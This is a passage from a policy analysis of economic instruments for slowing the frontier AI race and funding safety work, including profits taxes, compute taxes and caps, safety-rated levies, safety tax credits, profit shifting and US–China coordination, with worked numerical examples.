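
At s = 1.5, the conflict arises when the disaster risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become careful without help, because carelessness ruins too many of them. Below 33%, both developers are better off being careless, because the extra speed outweighs the risk.

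In the model, the developers themselves hand out sanctions and rewards. A company can slow down a careless rival by refusing to work with it, or help a careful one with staff and knowledge, but either action also slows the company that takes it. Sanctions strong enough to stop a careless rival make safety win throughout the conflict zone, even if they also stop the company that imposes them. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow the giver. If a company gives up 0.5 of its speed to add 1 to a careful rival's, safety wins at disaster risks above 67%, instead of 78%. Han and colleagues found that sanctions generally worked at least as well as rewards in the conflict zone, except when rewards slowed the giver considerably but sped up the recipient far more.

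Sanctions do damage when the risk is low. At a 20% risk, two careless companies get a payoff of 60 each and two careful ones only 50, but a company that can slow its careless rivals with little loss to itself still beats them. The whole population becomes careful and worse off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards don't have this effect because companies that help others fall behind careful companies that accept help and give none. Once the helpers disappear, careless companies overtake the careful ones, which is the better outcome at low risk. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that sanctions are stronger once it is known to be high.

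Part of this argument doesn't apply to a government. A government pays for a subsidy with taxes and loses no speed, so its rewards can help even if they are inefficient. But a government doesn't disappear when its rewards are unnecessary, so a generous subsidy could keep paying for precautions at a 20% risk. That would remove the protection against over-regulation. The loss would fall mainly on taxpayers, whereas a fine could stop useful development.

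The boundaries of the conflict zone carry over, because they depend only on speed and risk, not on who provides the incentives. They are probably too high for frontier AI, however, because a disaster in the model hurts only the careless developer. If a disaster also harmed the public by twice the value of the prize, carefulness would be better for society at a 20% risk too. Han's model rewards careful developers with extra speed, which is dangerous if speed itself adds to the risk, as it does in Gan's model. A subsidy should therefore pay for safety work without giving developers more compute for training. Subsidizing a single developer's compute can also backfire, since Jensen and colleagues found that helping a somewhat more careful developer can often be harmful.

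### Relabelling ordinary research

A subsidy also gives companies a reason to label other work as safety research. There is good evidence of similar relabelling in China, where the InnoCom programme cuts a company's income tax rate to 15% if it spends a large enough share of its revenue on research. The ordinary rate was 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. Since 2008, the required share has been 3% for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones.

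Suppose a company has revenue of 1 billion yuan and a profit of 100 million, and spends 25 million on research. It needs another 5 million in research spending to qualify for a tax break. If it moves 5 million yuan of office costs into its research accounts, it saves 10 million yuan in tax without doing any more research.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to study whether companies relabelled other spending as research to qualify for a tax cut. Many companies reported research spending just above the qualifying thresholds. In 2011 the programme raised reported research spending by 25% among large companies, 17% among medium-sized ones and 10% among small ones. But other administrative costs, which companies could most easily relabel as research, dropped sharply at the same thresholds. Chen and colleagues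 estimate that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled, even though companies had to pass a special audit to qualify.

At that rate, a developer that reported $500 million of safety spending would have done only $379 million of safety work. It could collect the American credit for raising its reported spending from $400 million while cutting its real safety work.

Arbel replies that developers already have every reason to spend on capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational and might damage their reputations. This addresses the worry that capability research would get extra money, but not the problem of relabelling, because a developer can collect the credit by changing its accounts without changing its research. If it reclassified $1 billion of ordinary model training as alignment research, a 25% credit on all qualifying spending would pay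 it $250 million. Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a developer could often point to real safety gains from ordinary training.

Chen and colleagues find that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit when companies can easily relabel other spending as research. Fewer companies claim the tax cut, so the authorities can audit each one more thoroughly. Frontier AI has so few developers that a tax authority could audit them all without a threshold and its abrupt cutoff. Expertise is the harder problem. Narotzki reports that tax officials might need retraining or outside experts to judge claims about AI safety. The publication rule in the American proposal would help them check that the research exists, but a published paper doesn't show whether the research cost $2 million or $20 million.

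### Grants to outside researchers

A government could avoid much of this by paying researchers directly.

| | Tax credit | Public grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the research | The developer | The government |
| Who can receive the money | Companies with tax to pay, unless the credit is refundable | Anyone, including universities and nonprofits |
| Work that would have happened anyway | Common, if the credit covers all spending | Less common, if the researchers have no other funding |
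| Staff and compute freed for capabilities | Possible | Possible if developers cut their own safety work in response |
| Access to the newest models | Yes | Only if developers agree |

For a given amount of public money, a tax credit and a grant can buy the same amount of research. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on safety research and the government introduces a 25% credit. If the developer keeps its own contribution at $300 million, total spending rises to $400 million, the state pays $100 million, and each public dollar buys a dollar of extra research. If total spending rises only to $350 million, the credit costs $87.5 million and each public dollar buys 57 cents of extra research. That figure falls further if the developer relabels other work as safety research. A $100 million grant to a university buys $100 million of research, less overheads, unless it replaces work that somebody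 else would have funded.

Grants can also pay for research that no developer would choose to do, such as a test that makes the developer's own model look dangerous. They suit safety methods that every developer can use. A university can publish such a method without falling behind in a race, but a company that does so bears the whole cost and helps its rivals. Arbel would reduce this problem by letting inventors patent safety methods and license them to everyone at modest rates.

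American public funding for AI safety is still small. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is less than the $125 million credit that a single developer could claim in the earlier example. The center writes voluntary standards and evaluates models, and Congress would still have to approve the spending after authorising it. The draft's sponsors later split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

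Outside researchers also need access to the systems they study, which money alone doesn't provide. A government could obtain that access by limiting a tax credit to developers that let researchers on public grants work with their newest models.

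## Developers and countries that a levy does not reach

A national government can only charge what it can reach, and developers can move some things out of its reach more easily than others.

| What one country charges | What can move abroad | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | The rights to a model, and the profits that the company reports from it | Staff, chips and research |
| Compute in its data centres | Training runs, and later new data centres | Existing data centres, and customers |
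| Developers based there, through a safety-rated levy or a compute cap | The company's headquarters | Its sales in the country |
| Sales to its customers | Nothing, but customers can switch to a model they run themselves | Developers' research |

Subsidies attract companies, so a country that pays for safety research doesn't drive its developers away. A safety-rated levy gives developers a reason to leave, and those with the worst ratings save the most by doing so. On the earlier figures, a developer with a rating of 1.5 owes $8.4 billion and one with a rating of 0.5 owes $2.8 billion. A government can reduce the incentive to leave by charging every developer that sells in the country, wherever it is based. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign developers that sell in the EU.

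### Profits that move on paper

Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, estimate that multinational companies moved $1,038 billion of profit to tax havens in 2023, or 34% of the profit they booked outside their home countries. They compare the profit that foreign-owned and local companies in a haven report for each dollar paid to workers, and treat the foreign-owned companies' excess as profit from somewhere else. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies reported about $8 of profit per dollar of pay, while local companies reported about 50 cents. *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* (2022), which uses companies' country-by-country reports, estimates more than $850 billion for 2017.

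AI developers are well placed to shift profits abroad, because their most valuable asset, the model, is a file. Suppose a developer sells the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country for $1 billion, and the subsidiary then collects $10 billion a year in licence fees. Tax authorities require the sale price to match what two unrelated companies would have agreed, but nobody has sold a similar model before. Gidron and colleagues note that this rule is hard to enforce and often poorly defined for assets such as patents and algorithms.

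Companies also move profits back when tax rates at home fall. In 2018 the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. The share of US companies' foreign profits in tax havens fell from over 50% that year to 41% in 2023, while the share for other countries' companies rose from 27% to 31%. *International Tax Avoidance by Multinational Firms* attributes the US decline to a few large companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Facebook, which moved intellectual property back to the United States. A separate US tax break on export income saved Alphabet and Nvidia about $4 billion each in a year, according to the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance. A heavy US tax on AI profits would give these companies a reason to move the property out again.

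Profit shifting costs governments revenue but has little effect on how much developers spend on the race. US companies book 13% to 15% of their total profits in tax havens. If the winner in the four-developer example moved 15% of its prize to a country with a 15% rate, the effective tax rate would fall from 30% to 27.75%, and each developer would spend $13.5 billion instead of $13.1 billion. Even if the winner moved half the prize, each would spend $14.5 billion.

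A national profits tax with full loss offset doesn't help foreign rivals either. If only two of the four developers paid it, each of the four would still spend $18.75 billion.

### Training runs that move abroad

A developer can train a model in one country and use it in another. Suppose a $1 billion training run would owe $300 million under a 30% compute tax, and the same run would cost $100 million more in an untaxed foreign data centre. The developer would save $200 million by training abroad, and could then copy the finished model home to serve its customers.

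To avoid a US tax by moving its computing abroad, a developer needs a large enough data centre there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A tax would therefore mostly affect where companies build next. ITIF reports that local opposition to data centres has already led AI companies to begin looking abroad, that Brazil and Mexico are attracting new investment, and that the United Arab Emirates hopes to become a hub.

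*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it, because companies rent compute across borders and own data centres in other countries. A government could still cover its developers' use abroad by charging each one for all the compute it uses worldwide. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so the US government could get most of the usage records from five American companies.

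A developer could then escape only by moving its headquarters, and US export rules give American developers a reason not to. Since November 2026, companies have needed a licence to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Because of the exemption, the rule doesn't stop an American developer from moving its training runs to those countries.

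### Two taxed developers and two untaxed ones

Suppose one country charges a 30% compute tax and two of the four developers in the example are based there. Let a be the compute that each taxed developer buys, b the compute that each untaxed one buys, and C the total, in billions of dollars before tax. A dollar's worth of compute costs the taxed developers $1.30, so they stop buying where

100·(C−a)/C² = 1.3

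and the untaxed developers stop where

100·(C−b)/C² = 1

Adding up the conditions for all four developers gives 300/C = 4.6, because the four amounts of compute sum to C. Total compute is therefore $65.2 billion. Putting that back into each condition gives the chances of winning:

a/C = 1 − 1.3·C/100 = 15%

b/C = 1 − C/100 = 35%

Each untaxed developer raises its compute from $18.75 billion to $22.7 billion, and each taxed developer cuts its compute to $9.9 billion. Total compute falls by 13%, compared with 23% when all four developers pay the tax. Under a cloud tax, developers that rent their chips and those that own them split the prize in the same way.

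The tax slows the race overall but speeds up its leaders. If compute grows fivefold a year, the tax brings the untaxed pair's models forward by about six weeks and delays the taxed pair's by nearly five months. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, the tax makes things worse.

A higher rate doesn't solve this. At 100%, the two taxed developers drop out and the other two spend $25 billion each. Total compute is then $50 billion, and no higher rate can reduce it further. The state also collects nothing, whereas the 30% tax raised $6 billion.

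Capping the same two developers' compute spending at $10 billion each would have nearly the same effect on the race as the 30% tax. Total compute would be $65.3 billion, and the uncapped developers would spend $22.7 billion each. Because the capped developers would pay no tax, they would expect to keep $5.3 billion each instead of $2.3 billion, and would have less reason to leave.

These results assume that chipmakers produce less when the taxed developers buy less. If the supply of chips is instead fixed at $75 billion, total compute doesn't fall. The price of chips falls by 13% and the untaxed developers buy what the others give up, so each untaxed developer ends up with $26.1 billion of compute, measured at the old price. The untaxed developers could also draw on chips that now do other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading developers use much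 less than the world's whole supply.

### The global minimum tax

Governments have already agreed on a way to limit profit shifting. More than 65 countries have begun to apply a 15% minimum tax on multinational companies, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). It covers groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue and requires an effective rate of 15% in every country where they operate. If a group books $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can collect the additional $1 billion needed to reach 15%. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, followed by other countries where the group operates.

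Since January 2026, a group with a US parent has been able to opt out of the global minimum tax charges that its home country or third countries would collect, as Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains. It still owes the local charge in any country that has introduced one. The negotiating countries accepted that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. The exemption seems to depend on Congress keeping a minimum tax and not cutting the corporate rate much. It may also lead some foreign groups to move their headquarters to the United States. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) says that the 147 participating countries will review whether the exemption keeps competition fair.

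Even without the exemption, a 15% minimum would not protect a high tax on AI profits from profit shifting. Moving $10 billion of profit from a country with a 21% rate to one with a 15% rate saves $600 million in tax. If the first country charged 50% on AI profits, as some US proposals would on excess profits, the same move would save $3.5 billion.

In *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with the economic effects of AI, proposes raising the global minimum tax rate for the most profitable companies. The rate would gradually rise above most national rates, perhaps to 25%, while each country would set its own rates for smaller companies. More of the tax would also go to the countries where the customers are. An existing plan, stalled by American objections, would let those countries tax a quarter of a large company's profits above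 a 10% margin. A company with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit has $20 billion above that margin. A country that accounts for a tenth of the company's customer spending could tax $500 million of profit under the existing plan, or $1 billion if the share rose from a quarter to half.

The Windfall Trust wants to protect public revenue as AI takes over work, not to slow developers down. It admits that companies might split up to avoid the higher rate, and that most experts would doubt that countries could agree. The proposal would stop a winner from hiding its profits, but as with any profits tax, its effect on the race would depend on how it treated losses. If only the winner could deduct its costs, a 25% rate would cut each developer's spending from $18.75 billion to $15.8 billion.

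### Collecting from customers or chipmakers

A government can keep developers from avoiding a levy by relocating if it taxes purchases by customers in its country, since customers mostly can't move. Suppose half of the $100 billion prize comes from customers in one country, and that country charges 30% on their purchases. The prize shrinks to $85 billion for all four developers, wherever they are based, and each spends $15.9 billion. This has half the effect of a worldwide 30% tax on the prize and gives no developer an advantage over another.

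A sales tax works less well on a foreign developer that sells mainly at home. A US sales tax, for example, would hardly affect a Chinese company with few American customers. It would also miss anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines, and higher prices for other models would encourage more people to do that.

A charge on chips would reach further. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, so the US government could collect the charge from three American companies. All four developers in the example would then pay the 30%, and total compute would fall by the full 23%.

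A charge that the chipmaker pays before a chip leaves the factory would also cover chips that are later smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that compute equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s was smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

The charge would miss the chips that already exist, equal to about 17 million H100s. At Stanford's figure of 3.3-fold growth a year, these would be about 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. The charge would also miss Chinese chips. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. But taxing everyone else's chips would make Huawei's more attractive, and the tax might benefit only Chinese buyers. The charge would fall just as heavily on hospitals and weather services as on frontier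 developers, unless the government refunded them.

### A levy that several countries share

If several countries charge the same levy, fewer developers fall outside it. In the example, if k of the four developers pay a tax at rate t, the derivation above gives total compute of 300/(4+kt).

| Developers that pay the 30% tax | Total compute ($bn, before tax) | Chance of winning for each taxed developer | Chance of winning for each untaxed developer |
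|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | – | 25% |
| 1 | 69.8 | 9% | 30% |
| 2 | 65.2 | 15% | 35% |
| 3 | 61.2 | 20% | 39% |
| 4 | 57.7 | 25% | – |

Each developer that joins the levy reduces total compute, but the reward for staying out grows. The last developer outside the levy expects to keep $15 billion, compared with $6.25 billion if its country joins. To make joining worthwhile, the other countries would have to impose costs of at least $8.8 billion on that developer, for example by taxing its sales or refusing it chips.

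Allies could also encourage countries to adopt a common levy by offering them access to shared data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership in which allied countries pool money to build the data centres for frontier AI. The partnership is meant to build advanced AI rather than tax it, but it could require countries to charge the levy before using the data centres. Any member could still cancel out the levy by returning the money to its developers as subsidies, a weakness that affects every instrument discussed here.

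### Would a national levy hand the race to China?

ITIF argues that an American compute tax would send investment elsewhere while doing little to slow AI worldwide. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

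The American lead over China in AI may be small. *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. The March figure comes from Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, so it may be a poor measure of a model's ability to do research or break into computers.

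A shorter lead could also make the leader less careful. In the earlier example from the race model of Bova and colleagues, a tax that cut the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.15 would lower the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.3 and raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 70%. An American levy could therefore ease the race among American companies but worsen the one with China.

One argument against this worry is that Chinese developers can't buy enough chips to take advantage of an American tax. In the earlier calculation, untaxed developers could buy as much compute as they liked. Suppose instead that three of the four developers are American and the fourth is Chinese, with access to only $9 billion of compute, about a seventh of what the other three use together. That is roughly the ratio of Chinese to American compute.

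| | No tax | 30% tax on the three American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of each American developer ($bn, before tax) | 20.6 | 15.5 |
| Compute of the Chinese developer ($bn) | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Total compute ($bn, before tax) | 70.9 | 55.4 |
| Chinese developer's chance of winning | 13% | 16% |

A compute tax on American developers alone cuts total compute by 22%, almost as much as a tax on everyone, and raises the Chinese developer's chance of winning by less than four percentage points. The American tax depends on export controls to work, because if the Chinese developer could buy chips freely, it would buy more as the Americans bought less.

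If 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, the ratio is about 7 to 1. At fivefold growth a year, that is a lead of about 15 months, and a 30% tax would cut it by about two months. This is a rough guide, because the figures cover whole countries and not the compute behind any one model. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

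The small gap in Arena scores between American and Chinese models is harder to explain if compute decides the race. American companies received $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, not counting any Chinese state spending. Chinese developers may stay close by learning from American models, through distillation and published research, in which case a slower American frontier would slow China too. They may also have found ways to do more with less compute, and then an American tax would reduce the American lead. Nobody has settled which explanation matters more, and much of the argument over a levy depends on it.

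Amodei is optimistic about a speed limit on self-improving AI that both the United States and China accept. The Times of Israel reports that he wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage, though he acknowledged that it would be hard to get China to cooperate. Wachter, the Oxford professor who suggested limiting data centres' electricity and water, called such coordination "highly unrealistic" at present.

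### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In early November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

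Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The United States and China are still in dispute over chips. Three days before the meeting, the United States announced its new licensing rule, meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and Bessent said they have ordered few while China tries to develop its own chips. Trump has suggested that the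 United States could sell China the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

The AI commitments that the American and Chinese presidents have announced cover talks, warnings and military decisions. None of them taxes or limits compute, or sets a pace for development, so for now an American levy would have to work without a Chinese one. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they may settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

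## One instrument for each problem

A government may have three separate complaints about the AI industry: a few owners collect most of the profits, developers go faster than they would if their rivals held back, and they do too little safety work. One levy is unlikely to deal with all three. Tinbergen (1952) explained why in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*. Economists normally take tax rates as given and work out what happens to employment or prices. A policymaker instead chooses the employment or prices she wants and works out the tax rates needed. Each target then adds an equation and each instrument adds an unknown, and three equations with one unknown generally have no solution. Tinbergen's rule is that a government needs at least as many instruments as it has independent targets.

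A chip tax and a tax on data-centre electricity both raise the price of compute, so in a race they count as nearly one instrument. An instrument also stops counting once it reaches a limit. For example, a safety-rated levy that has fallen to zero can't reward a developer any further unless the state starts paying the developer. Most instruments affect several targets at once, so a government has to set them together.

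### One tax and three targets

Suppose a government has three goals in the four-developer example. It wants to collect half of the developers' expected profit, leaving each with $3.1 billion instead of $6.25 billion. It wants to cut total compute from $75 billion to $40 billion. It also wants all four developers to run the $2 billion safety programme described earlier.

| Single instrument | Each expects to keep (goal: $3.1bn) | Total compute (goal: $40bn) | Developers running the programme (goal: 4) |
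|---|---|---|---|
| 50% profits tax with full loss offset | 3.1 | 75 | 0 |
| 87.5% compute tax | 6.25 | 40 | 0 |
| 47% tax on the prize, no deductions | 3.3 | 40 | 0 |
| 30% levy, cut to 8% for developers that run the programme | 4.25 | 69 | 4 |

The tax on the prize comes close to meeting two of the goals, but only by coincidence. It cuts spending and profit by the same proportion, so a government that used it to take 90% of the profit would also cut compute by 90%.

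The White House accord of September 2026 addresses only one of the three problems. Gan notes that it commits the companies to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI. In his racing model, the audits can lower the risk by improving safety work, but each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up.

### Raising money and slowing AI

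Raising revenue and slowing AI are separate targets too. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an article for the US research group Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that the two goals conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They are writing about jobs and the national debt, but the conflict also matters for racing.

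How serious it is depends on how strongly developers respond to the price of compute. Suppose a tax at rate t divides the compute that developers buy by (1+t)^e. Starting from $75 billion of compute, the tax raises, in billions of dollars,

75·t/(1+t)^e

The four developers have e = 1, because each spends $18.75 billion whatever compute costs. If e is 2, their spending falls as well.

| Tax on compute | Compute left, e = 1 | Revenue, e = 1 ($bn) | Compute left, e = 2 | Revenue, e = 2 ($bn) |
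|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 6.8 | 83% | 6.2 |
| 30% | 77% | 17.3 | 59% | 13.3 |
| 100% | 50% | 37.5 | 25% | 18.8 |
| 300% | 25% | 56.3 | 6% | 14.1 |

At e = 1, a higher rate always raises more money, so raising revenue doesn't conflict with cutting compute. At any e above 1, revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(e−1), which is 100% when e is 2. A government that wants to cut compute further has to accept less revenue. Compute use responds most strongly when some rivals escape the tax. For example, a 100% tax on only two of the four developers drove both out and raised nothing.

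Under a safety-rated levy, raising money conflicts with improving safety. The levy in the first table raises $17.3 billion if none of the four developers qualifies for the lower rate, and $5.6 billion if all of them do. An agency funded by this levy would lose about two thirds of its income if every developer qualified.

### Matching taxes to harms

Faivre and Cen match each harm of AI to the tax base closest to it. They suggest a charge on metered use for the strain that data centres put on local power and water, and a tax on rents for unusually high profits that come from scarcity or market power. They consider taxes on profits or on purchases of AI services to replace the payroll taxes that governments lose when AI displaces workers. They argue that the case for using a tax as a deterrent is stronger the closer its base is to the harmful activity, while a base close to profits suits redistribution.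 They would tax users when harm grows with use, and producers when building the system is itself dangerous.

Catastrophic risk fits this scheme badly. Faivre and Cen call both its probability and its expected harm inherently speculative, so nobody can say what tax rate would match the harm. For the dangers of very large models, they suggest taxes on excess or windfall profits, though they concede that these taxes don't put a price on any particular harm. In the four-developer example, a windfall tax on half the profit above $50 billion cut spending by only 4%, so such a tax would do more to pay for a response to these dangers than to prevent them.

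They prefer basing a tax on profits rather than a size threshold, because companies could restructure to stay below a threshold, much as they could split their training runs. A charge on every operation avoids that problem. They also worry that a company may treat any tax or charge as permission to carry on. They consider this especially troubling when the harm is irreversible, and give unsafe AI development as one example. They suggest that taxing privacy violations and discrimination may be wrong in principle.

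Deciding who counts as an AI developer is also hard, because companies adapt one another's models in many layers. Faivre and Cen suggest relying on how companies describe their own products. If a company markets its product as AI, the government could tax all of its data-centre activity. This would discourage exaggerated claims about AI, but it could also lead a company like Google to stop mentioning AI when it sells advertising.

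Their political argument may matter more than their economic one. The US Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A compute tax could pass through reconciliation, but a compute cap probably couldn't, because Senate rules let members strike provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. The same rules could threaten the part of a safety-rated levy that sets standards and gives auditors access. A government that found a cap and a tax equally good on the merits might therefore choose the tax.

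### The instruments side by side

The table compares the instruments by what a government would have to measure and how developers could respond.

| Instrument | Decision it changes | When it bites | Main way to avoid it | What the state must measure | Effect on rivals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits tax, full loss offset | Entry | Refunds in loss years, payments in profitable ones | Book profits in a low-tax country | Income and costs | None on their spending |
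| Windfall tax | Total spending, slightly | After a developer has won | Book profits abroad | Profit above the threshold | Very small |
| Revenue or token tax | Total spending, if investors expect it to last | From the first sale | Sell AI inside other products | Sales, or tokens that companies count themselves | They pay too on sales in the country |
| Compute tax | Compute | From the first training run | Train abroad, or use better algorithms | Chip use, wherever the chips are | They buy more compute if they can get chips |
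| Compute cap | Compute | When a developer reaches the limit | Split runs, or use better algorithms | The largest runs, or yearly totals | Much the same as a compute tax |
| Safety-rated levy | Share given to safety | With each new rating | Improve the score without improving safety, or hide incidents | Chip use and safety practice | They gain, unless the levy covers every seller in the country |
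| Safety tax credit | Share given to safety | When a developer can use the credit | Relabel ordinary research | Spending on real safety work | They may move in to claim it |

None of these instruments acts directly on the release date, the last of the five decisions that a racing developer makes.

### Three instruments at once

The obvious approach is to tax profits to address rents, tax compute to address racing, and charge a lower levy rate to developers that do more safety work. Suppose every developer pays a 30% tax on profits, with full loss offset, and a 55% tax on compute, which falls to 30% if it runs the safety programme. All four developers run the programme. Total compute falls from $75 billion to $57.7 billion, and the state collects $17.3 billion from compute and $5.1 billion from profits.

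The levy can serve two purposes because it has two rates. The 30% that developers pay slows the race, and the 25-point gap between the rates funds the safety programme. The profits tax changes neither effect as long as developers can deduct the levy. If they can't, each dollar of levy costs them a full dollar after tax while each dollar of compute costs 70 cents, so a 30% levy has the same effect as a deductible levy of 43%. Total compute then falls to $52.5 billion. That reduction might be welcome, but it would be an unintended result of the deduction rule.

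Under the package, each of four developers also expects to keep only about $3 billion, so if entry costs $5 billion, the fourth stays out. The remaining three each expect $6.4 billion and together buy $51.3 billion of compute. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, AGI is safer when fewer developers compete. A government that still wanted four competitors, perhaps to keep prices low, would have a fourth target and would need a fourth instrument, such as a subsidy for entrants.

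Replacing the compute tax with a $10 billion cap on each developer's compute lets the profits tax raise more revenue. Each of the four developers then expects a profit of $15 billion, so a 30% profits tax collects $18 billion in total, compared with $7.5 billion without the cap. But the cap makes the safety discount harder to set. The programme still costs a developer $4 billion, including the effect of its lower chance of winning. With a levy on only $10 billion of compute, covering that cost takes a discount of 40 percentage points instead of 21. A fixed fee that falls with good ratings would avoid this problem.

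**Safety credits.** A profits tax also reduces a developer's gain from the testing that a safety credit is meant to encourage. With a 25% credit, the earlier $1.5 billion testing programme was worth running. A 30% profits tax lowers the programme's value to a developer from $1.25 billion to $875 million. A profitable conglomerate can deduct what the credit doesn't cover, so its cost falls to $788 million and it keeps the programme. A start-up with a one-in-four chance of using the deduction expects to pay $1.04 billion, so it drops the programme. The credit would have to rise to about 37% to bring it back. Refunding the tax value of losses would be simpler and would also remove the start-up's disadvantage in the race.

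**Safety experiments.** If each developer gives 5% of its compute to safety, a 30% compute tax cuts safety compute from $940 million to about $720 million. A government could refund the tax on safety work, but Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research is much harder to tell apart from capability research than training is from running a finished model. Even genuine safety research can make models more capable.

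Gan asks whether extra chips for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In his model, a developer that does this, mostly early on, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the dangerous period. Taking the chips from research delays every capability, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better models.

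Which source is cheaper depends on how a developer already uses its chips. Research is the cheaper source if it takes more than about 64% of compute, even if customers could use every chip that research frees at the end of the dangerous period. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, though some of that was presumably safety work or internal use. On those figures, a government should tax research chips and exempt those that serve customers. Cloud companies' usage records could roughly separate the two.

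Timing creates another conflict. He finds that safety compute should be highest relative to customers' compute at the start, because knowledge gained early protects everything that comes later, but a compute tax meant to slow growth has to rise every year. A single levy that started low and rose would encourage safety work least when that work is most valuable, so the discount needs its own schedule.

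The right mix of instruments also changes as AI improves. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), which studies inequality and not racing, finds that a profits tax can't fully protect displaced workers early on, because AI companies' rents are still small. The government also has to tax the workers whom AI makes more productive. The profits tax is enough on its own only once AI is productive enough. If a government waited for large profits before dealing with racing, most of the race would already be over.

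**Paying for oversight.** The assignment needs auditors, who would cost little compared with what the taxes raise. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at most $10 million for fiscal 2026. The 0.1% charge suggested earlier to pay for scorers would raise almost six times as much, even on the smaller total of $57.7 billion. Fees on tobacco companies already help to pay for their supervision by the US Food and Drug Administration. The law would have to reserve the money for oversight, since tax revenue otherwise goes into the general budget. It would be better to take the money from the basic charge on compute than from the safety discount, whose revenue falls as developers improve.

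### Other answers

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles prefer having a regulator approve releases in stages to relying on a simple tax. Approval acts on the release date, which no instrument in the table does, so it could be added to the package without replacing anything. It would leave the rents unchanged and might not slow research much, since developers could still race to apply first. It also depends on the same tests and auditors as a safety-rated levy, and a regulator that misjudged a model would make a larger mistake by approving it than by setting its levy slightly too low.

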